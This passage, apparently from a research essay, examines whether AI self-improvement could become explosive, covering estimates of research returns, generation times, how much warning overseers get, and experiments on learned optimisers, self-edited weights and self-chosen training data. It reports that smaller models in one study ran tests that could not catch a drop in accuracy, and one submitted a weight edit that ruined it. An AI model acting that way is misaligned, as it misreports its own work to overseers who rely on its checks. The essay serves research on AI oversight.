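To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems has become about 28% more efficient each year, while the computing workforce has grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought treats that figure with great caution. Its other estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

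| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision figure the most relevant to leading AI systems, but they adjust it for what it leaves out. Improvements made after pretraining might raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting new abilities, not just ways to achieve old ones with less computing power, might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. Because all this progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing quickly, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could move r across the threshold, so the estimate makes accelerating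 progress plausible but does not show that it is likely.

Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out values below 1. They measured research effort partly by counting papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere. The transformer, for example, relies on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. If effort outside the measured field grew more slowly, the true r would be higher. If AI researchers can't make up for a lack of extra compute, r would be much lower, and below 1 in every case on Ho and Whitfill's figures.

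They also doubt that the model applies to such a fast change. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas automation might multiply research effort many times over in a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of brilliant researchers would finish everything immediately, when real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. It also treats more copies of an AI system as equivalent to better systems. As Ho and Whitfill point out, an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little.

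Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, addresses this last problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by splitting software progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency determines how much research the chips can do on tasks AI has already mastered, while capability determines what share of research tasks AI can do. Each has its own r, and both must exceed 1. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need humans, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor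 of ten. His model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and training.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher r of 1.39, based on the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 in a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. That λ is well above the usual ceiling of 1. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, so this isn't a fully independent check on Forethought's work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from other fields of research and from the money that growth generates. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

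A model's precise results can make it easy to overlook how weak its inputs are. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Current evidence leaves open whether r is above or below 1, and nobody has measured it for a system that does all its own research.

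### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, any r above 1 leads to a singularity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on an assumption economists make for convenience, namely that the speed of progress is a power of A. Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the more general

speed of A = f(A)

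where f can be any rule that links present ability to further progress. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time to a singularity:

time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, if f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1. But if f(A) is A × log(A), the total is infinite, so A is finite at every date, though it still outgrows every exponential. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so if A rises from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after.

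This could happen if researchers learned a little from one another, so that each of A researchers became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form in 2003, partly because it avoids infinity. In continuous models, though, Ord regards it as a narrow case that a small amount of duplication could rule out. It becomes the normal case once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

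### Generation time

Each AI system must be designed and trained before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. Each turn adds a finite amount to A, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many turns happen before then.

That requires the generation time to fall quickly towards zero. If successive generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, they all fit into one year. If they take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the generation number), their total grows without limit and no singularity occurs, even though each is shorter than the last. The times must therefore have a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. The other requirement, boundlessness, is that A eventually passes every level. A singularity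 occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

The size of each improvement has surprisingly little effect on whether a loop reaches a singularity, where A becomes infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares two loops. In the first, the nth turn multiplies A by 2^A, but the generation time falls only as 1/n, so the loop never reaches a singularity. In the second, the nth turn adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the loop does reach one.

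In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If the intervals kept halving, the entire infinite series of doublings would be over after four years. But chip factories can't speed up indefinitely, and each doubling has so far needed more work than the last.

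Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding to the standard equation a fixed delay between the discovery of an improvement and its use by AI researchers. Any delay, however short, prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r. This is one argument for mandatory waiting periods, but progress can still be extremely fast. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months.

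Ord expects generation times to reach a floor. Some improvement loops, such as replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology, take decades. Improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains probably run out if the model itself doesn't change. He expects an explosion, if one occurs, to go through phases. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time can't fall further, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and ability eventually levels off.

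Ord stresses that none of this makes rapid self-improvement safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, the curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would happen every year. He also concedes that his categories describe what happens as A or time goes to infinity, so measurements over a few years can't show which one applies. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued, even though it looks explosive.

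The choice of what A measures also matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ord points out that this number could become infinite if a model performed that kind of task with perfect reliability. The model might still lack other abilities, including continual learning.

Generation time probably matters more for oversight than whether growth is singular. If each generation takes three months and its weights stay frozen until the next one arrives, reviewers have three months to test it, however much better it is than the last. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would also show how much time reviewers have.

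### What more frequent updating adds

Continual learning could change several terms in the growth equation, although the equation has no term for it. If copies of a system pooled what they learned, they would duplicate less of one another's work, which would raise λ. Raising λ from 0.6 to 0.8 with β at 0.75 would raise r from 0.8 to about 1.07, just above the threshold. Nobody has shown that pooling has an effect of this size. Continual learning would more obviously change the time between updates, which might fall from months to days.

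More frequent updates don't by themselves produce much faster growth. Suppose a system improves at an annual rate of 100%. With one update at the end of the year, it becomes twice as able. With two updates of 50% each, it becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as able, because the second builds on the first. Monthly updates raise this to 2.61 times, and it can't exceed about 2.72 (the constant e), however often the system updates. With daily updates, each one adds only about 0.27%, and ability still takes about eight months to double. If a significant change means a doubling, C is about eight months, even though the weights change every day.

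The result is completely different if every generation doubles ability, however short it is:

| Updates per year | Growth in a year at an annual rate of 100% | Growth in a year if every update doubles ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 2.25 times | 4 times |
| 12 | 2.61 times | 4,096 times |
| 52 | 2.69 times | 2^52, or about 4.5 quadrillion times |

The middle column divides a fixed amount of progress among more updates, while the right-hand column adds a full doubling with every update, however little time went into it. With weekly doublings, a system would become about 380 times as capable during a 60-day review.

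Ord points out that frequent compounding is worth much more when growth is already faster than exponential. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1, and its annual growth rate is 100% at that level, 200% at an ability of 2, and so on. If the system updates once a year, its ability doubles in the first year. With monthly updates, it becomes 6.9 times as able, because each gain raises the growth rate for the following months. With continuous updates, it reaches a singularity at the end of the year. This example assumes far stronger feedback than most estimates of r support. If r is below 1, shorter delays between updates bring some gains forward, but growth still slows down.

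### What the fast scenario has to assume

Continual learning alone would make progress explosive only if something close to the right-hand column held, with the gain from each generation not shrinking in proportion to the generation's length. This is a strong assumption, because when a generation shortens from six months to one week, researchers have a twenty-sixth of the time to find improvements, so they would have to work 26 times as productively to achieve the same doubling.

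Continual learning might shorten a six-month generation once without reducing the gain per generation, if most of the six months was spent waiting. Suppose researchers find a useful improvement in a week but can't use it until the next training run, 25 weeks later. Continual learning would remove the wait, and the gain could stay the same. But a further cut, from a week to a day, would also leave less time to find the improvement.

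Doubling times keep shrinking only if the researchers keep getting faster. In Solomonoff's loop, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so they do the same amount of work for the next generation in half the time. Updating the weights more often doesn't shorten doubling times unless the updates make the system better at research. The threshold at r = 1 therefore still applies, because each doubling must increase research output by more than it increases the difficulty of the next one.

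Pooling experience from many copies of the system could also sustain the gains, as long as the copies encountered different problems. If they all encountered the same problem, most of the pooled experience would be repetition.

Researchers could test the assumption by training copies of the same system with monthly, weekly or daily updates, keeping total compute equal, and measuring how much each improves over several months. If the gain per update falls in proportion to the interval, the middle column is the better guide, but if it stays nearly constant, the fast scenario becomes much more credible.

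### How much warning people might get

Progress comes in separate ideas at uneven intervals, which Li and colleagues model as improvements that arrive at random, at a rate that rises with A. They use an r of 1.39 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months as an illustration, not a forecast. If each idea improves A by 1%, an observer needs to see 130 ideas to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. That takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the singularity. If each idea doubles A, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months to arrive and usually leave between 0.85 and 2.8 months. That might be less time than a single 60- to 90-day review would take.

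The model's observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows in advance what acceleration would look like. Real overseers would have neither advantage, though they could use evidence the model leaves out, such as internal company records.

The same researchers also model whether oversight keeps up with capability when a fixed share of AI labour works on oversight. Oversight research has its own λ and β. If λ minus β is larger for oversight than for capability research, oversight eventually pulls ahead, and if it is smaller, oversight falls ever further behind. Moving the share from 10% to 50% affects when this happens, but not which one ends up ahead, unless the two differences are exactly equal. Steadily increasing the share can prevent a singularity. With their figures, the share would have to reach 47% when A is ten times its starting level and 85% when A is 1,000 times its starting level.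 Even without a singularity, oversight can fall behind, as it does in one of their examples where capability grows only exponentially.

The size of the oversight budget still matters, because the result concerns the very long run and a larger budget could give people more time when they most need it. Treating oversight as a single quantity to compare with capability is a considerable simplification. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder and how much it benefits from extra labour, as well as how much companies spend on it.

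## Experiments on improving gradient descent

In the growth equation, a gain in software efficiency has the same effect whatever its source. But the training method matters especially to the argument about self-improvement, because gradient descent doesn't improve as the network it trains improves. The same short formula updates a network that produces gibberish and one that can prove theorems. A system that could improve or replace the formula would remove a limit on how fast it learns.

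The model with a single weight shows how much improving gradient descent can help. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step covers 40% of the remaining distance to the right weight, so the distance shrinks from 2 to 1.2 and then to 0.72. The rule stays the same however many steps are taken. Someone who noticed the pattern could raise the learning rate to 0.125, and the weight would reach 3 in a single step. After that, even a perfect optimiser couldn't improve the model, because it would already fit its only example.

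### The comparison with natural selection

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared improvement by an AI with improvement by natural selection. Selection is a simple process that has produced far more complicated things, such as cats. A cat learns a great deal, but its knowledge dies with it, and nothing it does changes how selection works. The products of selection have changed the process only a few times, such as when cells, DNA and sexual reproduction evolved, and biologists divide the history of life by such events.

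Human designers work much faster than natural selection, but Yudkowsky pointed out that although science has improved how people think, they haven't been able to redesign their brains. He described the brain as a "protected" level, as natural selection was before it. An AI that understood and could rewrite all of its own code would have no protected level, so each improvement could speed up the search for the next.

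In this comparison, gradient descent corresponds to selection and the trained network to the cat. The match isn't exact, because people keep improving gradient descent, increasingly with help from AI. One objection to the original comparison was that such feedback is very old. Animals' brains have influenced the evolution of brains through the choice of mates, and each generation of computers helps engineers design the next. The disagreement is then about how strong the feedback would become. In another essay, from December 2008, Yudkowsky expected an extreme result. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later repost of that essay, summarises his view that a process good at developing other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when someone turns it on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely.

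Researchers have tried to improve on gradient descent in several ways that are easy to confuse. A better optimiser reaches the same loss in fewer steps, which saves compute. A better learning rule produces more lasting ability from the same experience, which would matter most where experience is scarce. Direct editing writes new values into the weights without training.

### Optimisers that a computer found

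Most language-model developers use AdamW, a version of gradient descent that people designed by hand. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) replaced the hand-written formula with a small neural network that takes in information about the training run and outputs the weight changes. Training this network on a wide range of tasks took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 333 years on one of Google's AI chips.

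VeLO reportedly trained networks at least four times as fast as Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on half of a set of test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them, even though the researchers had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task. But *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent test on an industry benchmark, found that VeLO reduced the training loss no faster than competing optimisers. VeLO also needs the number of training steps in advance, which makes it a poor fit for a system that never stops learning.

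An approach that takes less compute is to let a computer search for a formula. One such search produced an optimiser called Lion in 2023, and its developers reported that it beat Adam on many tasks. In later tests with careful tuning, Lion and similar optimisers were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW.

### Muon and the problem of fair comparison

Those tests come from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on language models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. The researchers found good evidence for their suspicion that many published speed-ups came from badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a commonly used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a small model, so a new optimiser that appears to double training speed may be no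 faster than well-tuned AdamW.

The best-known rival to AdamW is Muon, which was also designed by people. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon treats the weights in a layer as a matrix and adjusts the whole matrix together. Two other matrix-based optimisers, Soap and Kron, also did well. After Wen and colleagues tuned all the optimisers, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much text as the fastest ones to reach the same loss at the smallest model size. At 1.2 billion weights, it needed 1.1 times as much. In the growth equation, these speed-ups are about half and a seventh of a doubling of software efficiency, respectively.

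If the advantage shrinks with size, it might almost vanish in the largest models. However, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights for Muon, Soap and the related optimiser Shampoo. The studies differed in how they adjusted settings such as the learning rate as the models grew. Wen and colleagues tuned the smaller models thoroughly but extrapolated the settings for the largest, because tuning it would have taken too much computation. Some of the decline they found may therefore be due to settings that suited Muon less well at that size. Their figure of 1.1 was also for models trained on eight times the usual amount of text for their size, which could explain part of the gap.

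Neither study tested a model with more than 1.4 billion weights, and the leading models are probably hundreds of times larger. But the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with a version of Muon, so at least one company judged the gain worth having at full scale. The best optimiser people have designed since AdamW probably saves between a tenth and a third of the compute for pretraining. AdamW dates from 2019 and Muon from 2024, so this saving represents about five years' progress by a large research field.

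Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse near the end of a run, when developers usually lower the learning rate. An AI system that redesigns its own training could therefore pick the worse optimiser if it relied on quick tests, and it may have to wait for complete runs to know whether a change helped.

### AI agents that search for better optimisers

*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, is the clearest measurement of how well AI systems do this work. It uses a public contest in which people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, mostly by changing the optimiser. Prime Intellect gave the task to 18 leading models, which made 153 runs without human help. Judging from the scores, the starting recipe took about 3,290 steps and the human record, as of August 2026, was about 2,600.

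| Model | Steps after one day | Best result (steps) | Agent time | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

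This is probably the strongest result of 2026 in which AI systems improved an optimiser on their own, and those models already have successors. In under nine days, Fable 5 made most of the improvement that a community of human competitors had made. That improvement is modest, however. The human record is about 1.27 times as fast as the starting recipe and Fable 5's is about 1.21 times as fast, on a model with only 162 million weights. A step count also doesn't show whether the agent found a new idea or applied a known one well.

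Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day but only 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. Each further step was harder to remove, and β in the growth equation measures this increase in difficulty. A slowdown is more likely on a fixed task, because no optimiser can get below some minimum number of steps. The slowdown in the contest therefore doesn't show that AI research in general gets harder at the same rate.

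In the speedrun, an agent designs an optimiser, tests it on a complete run and tries again. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 instead monitors the loss and the gradients and rewrites the optimiser's code during a run. For example, it can lower the learning rate when the loss suddenly jumps, or change how only one part of the network learns. This is closer to self-directed training, although the agent is separate from the model it trains and much larger.

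The researchers tested it on small language models for which nobody had tuned a recipe. One was a model of Amharic, an Ethiopian language, scored by how many bits it needs to encode a sentence (fewer is better):

| Training method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| Official recipe with the agent | 81.11 |
| Recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| The same tuned recipe with the agent | 80.73 |

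An ordinary search over learning rates could therefore achieve most of the agent's gain. After that search, the agent improved the score by only 0.2%. But the search takes several training runs and the agent needs just one, which is an advantage for a system that has to learn from new experience as it arrives. On image generation, the agent also beat two official recipes, in one case lowering a standard measure of error from 2.18 to 1.83. The agent kept nothing from one run to the next, so its knowledge of optimisers would not grow with more runs.

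Other systems do keep records. *OPTScientist* (2026) divides the search among four agents. One proposes hypotheses, another turns them into optimiser programs, a third tests the programs and a fourth criticises the results. The system records successes and failures in a shared memory that guides the next round. *A-Train* (2026) uses a single coding agent to redesign both the learning algorithm and the software that runs it. Both systems can build on their earlier discoveries, but they accumulate only notes and programs, and the model that does the searching doesn't become more capable.

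### Better learning rules

A faster optimiser trains a network towards the same goal in less time. In reinforcement learning, the learning rule also determines what the network is trained towards, because rewards are occasional and the rule has to estimate which actions led to them. Researchers have spent decades designing such rules by hand. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind used a machine to discover one instead.

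The experiment had two levels of learning. At the lower level, many agents played video games, and each adjusted its weights towards targets supplied by a second network. At the upper level, the researchers adjusted the second network so that its targets led the agents to earn more reward. The second network gradually became a learning rule. The version they developed on 57 Atari games outperformed existing hand-designed rules on those games and also did well on games not used to develop it. Rules discovered using a larger and more varied set of games performed even better.

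This is stronger evidence than a speed-up on one task, because the rule carried over to new tasks. It also suggests that more experience can produce a better way of learning from experience, which the fast scenario requires. But the agents still used gradient descent to move towards their targets, and the researchers used it to improve the rule. The rule changed only the target, so gradient descent itself remained a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense. Video games also provide unlimited practice and an exact score.

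*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) extends the search to the reinforcement learning algorithms that developers use to train language models. In its system, POISE, language-model agents propose and test algorithms. An archive links each proposal to its code, its results and the earlier proposals it came from. This is a more direct route to self-improvement than the Atari experiments, because an algorithm that worked well at full scale could help train the next version of the agents that found it. So far, POISE has shown only that such a search is feasible.

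Google's Nested Learning, introduced above as a remedy for forgetting, also challenges the distinction between a network and its training method. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning problems inside one another, each with its own stream of information. On this view, training the weights and picking up a pattern from a prompt are the same kind of process at different speeds. A designer can add more levels, including one that learns how another level should change.

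They built a model called HOPE on this principle. It combines a part that modifies itself with a memory system whose sections update at different rates. According to Transformer, HOPE outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks, but the versions tested had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the benchmarks measured how well it kept old memories, not whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. People still organized and supplied its training data. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

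HOPE comes closer than the other systems to having a learning rule that changes with experience, but its designers decided which parts could change and first trained the whole model by conventional means. Its results don't show that HOPE learns faster the longer it runs. Testing that would require giving it a long series of new subjects and measuring whether it needed fewer examples to learn the later ones.

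### A model that edits its own weights

Fan and colleagues had an open model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights without gradient descent. In earlier work, Takehi and colleagues used a leading model to edit a much smaller one.

Each session lasted up to three hours and began with the model's marked answers to 256 practice problems. The model could run itself up to 20 times to see what a change did. In a paired test, the original and edited versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds, so differences were more likely to come from the edit. The software prevented some shortcuts, such as multiplying a whole block of weights by one number.

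Once the model settled on an edit, the software tested it on 256 reserved problems that the model couldn't read. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit. In three of the eight sessions, the model had already rejected everything it tried, based on its own tests. In two more, it withdrew an edit after the reserved test showed almost no gain. Of the three edits it submitted, one raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The other two raised it by 4.0 and 6.6 points, and with eight answers to each problem, chance is very unlikely to explain either gain.

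The best edit simply raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of a particular type. The model explained that this would make information in those layers decay faster, so that long chains of reasoning would get stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens before they finished, and so scored nothing, fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Almost the whole gain came from finishing more answers, since accuracy among finished answers hardly changed (86.1% before the edit and 86.3% after).

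Raising the token limit might have produced the same gain without changing the weights. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were stuck in a repeating loop, so most of the unfinished ones had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. A higher limit would probably have let the model complete some of them, though each would have taken more computation. The edit requires no extra computation per answer.

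As Fan and colleagues emphasise, the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so the three edits were separate attempts. Their results happened to arrive in ascending order, which would occur one time in six if the order were random. Nobody has yet tested whether the improved model would be any better at finding a further edit.

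The smaller models failed in different ways. About 90% of the 2-billion-weight model's code failed to run, and at one point the model wrote that it had no weights it could edit. The 4-billion-weight model tested its edits 17 times, and the edited version got every problem wrong each time. The model still kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and tested the results only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not detect a drop in accuracy. It then submitted the edit that reduced its accuracy to zero.

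These failures suggest that the ability to run good experiments matters more than access to the weights. The 27-billion-weight model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, made small changes and dropped those that failed. But the evidence that this ability depends on size is weak, since each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. The smaller models also didn't have the reserved test that the largest model later received, which would have shown that the 9-billion-weight model's edit had ruined it.

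In a separate experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of each model by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of values. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's weights were corrupt. The largest model compared the biggest value in each matrix with a typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 163 in the others it checked. The model then capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and 19 others. The damaged copy solved none of 200 unseen problems before the repair and 33% afterward, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

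The repair also worked on images, which the model hadn't used in its tests. Across six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The diagnosis was right, but the repair included 19 unnecessary changes. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55% of the mathematics problems, 22 points more than with all the changes. The fault was also unusually visible. Noise 20 or 60 times the normal spread had left the model about as accurate as before, so the researchers had to plant a far larger error to break it. Missing knowledge or a weak skill would leave no such obvious mark in the weights.

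Weight editing could still matter for oversight, because a session takes only a few hours on a single GPU. If such edits became reliable and large, C, the time a system takes to change significantly, could be much shorter than the weeks or months of an ordinary training run. Each edit is also a short program, which people can read and reverse more easily than billions of small changes from gradient descent. But reading an edit isn't enough to know what it does. Few people could have predicted that "raise this setting by 0.5" would make the model finish more mathematics problems, or could say what else it affected. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every self-edited model for safety and approve it before anyone uses it.

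### Whether one improvement helps to find the next

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, came closest to self-improvement inside a working company. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its discoveries made a central calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced the total training time by 1%. Gemini had therefore helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models, but halving the training time would take 69 improvements of 1% each. The discovery also only sped up the arithmetic on the chips, without changing gradient descent itself.

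For a self-improvement loop to work, more capable models have to find better training methods, and those methods have to produce more capable models. The speedrun gives some support for the first step. In one day, Opus 5 removed 245 steps from the starting recipe, more than twice as many as Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed more than twice as many as GPT-5.5. The support for the second is weaker. The gains from better optimisers that have survived careful tuning are between about 1.1 and 1.4 times, and a company that saved a third of its training compute would get a somewhat better model for its money, but not a new kind of learner. None of these experiments has reached a second turn of the loop, but if every turn made training 1.4 times as efficient, ten turns would make it 29 times as efficient, compared with only 2.6 times if the gain per turn were 1.1.

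In each case, people also did an important part of the work by deciding what to improve and how to measure it. Yang considers both tasks obstacles to autonomous self-improvement, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. A system can reduce the number of training steps or increase its score in mathematics when someone provides an exact test. If its only instruction is to become more capable, it has to choose its own goals and recognise whether a change has helped. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, is more optimistic and told Schlak that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining.

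The modest gains don't rule out a much better learning rule, and Byrnes thinks the brain already uses one. The gains also fit neither half of Yudkowsky's prediction, but none of the experiments tested it fairly, because none used an improved system to improve itself further. Fan and colleagues suggest letting the edited model run the next session on its own new weights. Comparing a long chain of such sessions with an equal number that each start from the original model would show whether later edits come more easily or whether the first few had already made the easy improvements.

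## Experiments on models that choose their own training data

The model in Fan and colleagues' experiment wrote its own weight changes, but people chose the problems it practised on. A system could instead keep gradient descent unchanged and choose its own training data. If it learns much more from well-chosen examples than from random ones, it would need less experience for each significant change, and C would fall.

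### What choosing can gain in theory

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and it can pick any number and be told whether that number is above or below the cut-off. If it starts with 0.5 and keeps picking the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves the range, which is 1/1024 wide after 10 answers. If the numbers are random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 answers for similar precision, because a thousand random numbers lie about 1/1000 apart on average. To locate the cut-off to within one in a million, it needs 20 answers if it picks the numbers and about a million if they are random.

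The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2005 that this exponential saving disappears for some problems. His proof concerned lines that separate two kinds of points, but a simpler case shows why. If the answer is "yes" only inside an interval covering 1/1000 of the range, almost every question gets a "no", which rules out only a narrow strip, so the learner may need about 1,000 questions however cleverly it chooses them. If the interval covers a tenth of the range, about ten evenly spaced questions find it, and about seven more at each end locate its edges to within 1/1000 of the range. Choosing questions therefore helps a learner much more with refining something it has partly found than with finding something rare.

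Wrong answers also reduce the advantage of choosing examples. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer, which preserves most of the advantage. But Rui Castro and Robert Nowak showed in 2008 that the advantage is no longer exponential if the answers become close to coin flips near the cut-off, where the most useful questions are. Matti Kääriäinen had proved a related limit in 2006. If even the best available rule disagrees with a share η of the answers, a learner needs at least about (η/ε)² answers to come within ε of that rule. With η at 10% and ε at 0.1%, that is 10,000 answers, about a tenth of the roughly 100,000 needed by a learner that takes examples at random.

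All these results assume that someone or something answers the questions. A language model can write any number of questions, but it still needs a source of correct answers.

### Models that write their own study material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data and people supply the questions and answers used to test it. The researchers gave a model with 7 billion weights a short passage and asked it to list statements that follow from the passage. Software then trained a copy of the model on the list, using LoRA, and asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The copy's accuracy served as the reward. In each round, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained it to write lists more like the best ones. Testing each list three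 times took 750 small training runs per round, or about six hours on two GPUs.

| Training material | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

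The model learned to write study material that worked slightly better for it than material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Its accuracy rose to 43.7% after the first round of training and 47.0% after the second, but later rounds added little. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. The untrained model reached 49.4% when it was simply asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. Two rounds of reward training raised that to 55.6%, with nearly all of the gain coming in the first round.

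In a second test, on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples and also set its own learning rate and number of training passes. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before reward training. But the researchers had picked eight test puzzles that they knew the model could solve with good settings, and it solved all eight when people chose the settings.

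SEAL included no method for preventing forgetting. When the model updated itself on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually over eight updates but did not collapse. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), still lets the model choose only data and training settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

### Models that set their own problems

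In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a model choose the problems too. The model alternates between setting short programming problems and solving them. To set a problem, it writes a program and an input, and a code runner executes the program to find the output. The model then has to work out a missing piece, which can be the output, an input that would produce it, or a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The code runner checks the answer. The researchers supplied a single starting example, a program that returns its input.

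The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. It attempts each one several times, and if s is the share of attempts that succeed,

reward for setting the problem = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves once gets a reward of 0.875, one that it solves four times gets 0.5, and one that it always or never solves gets 0. Questions with a certain outcome were also worthless in the cut-off example. The best question in that example had even odds, but this reward is highest for problems that the model solves only once.

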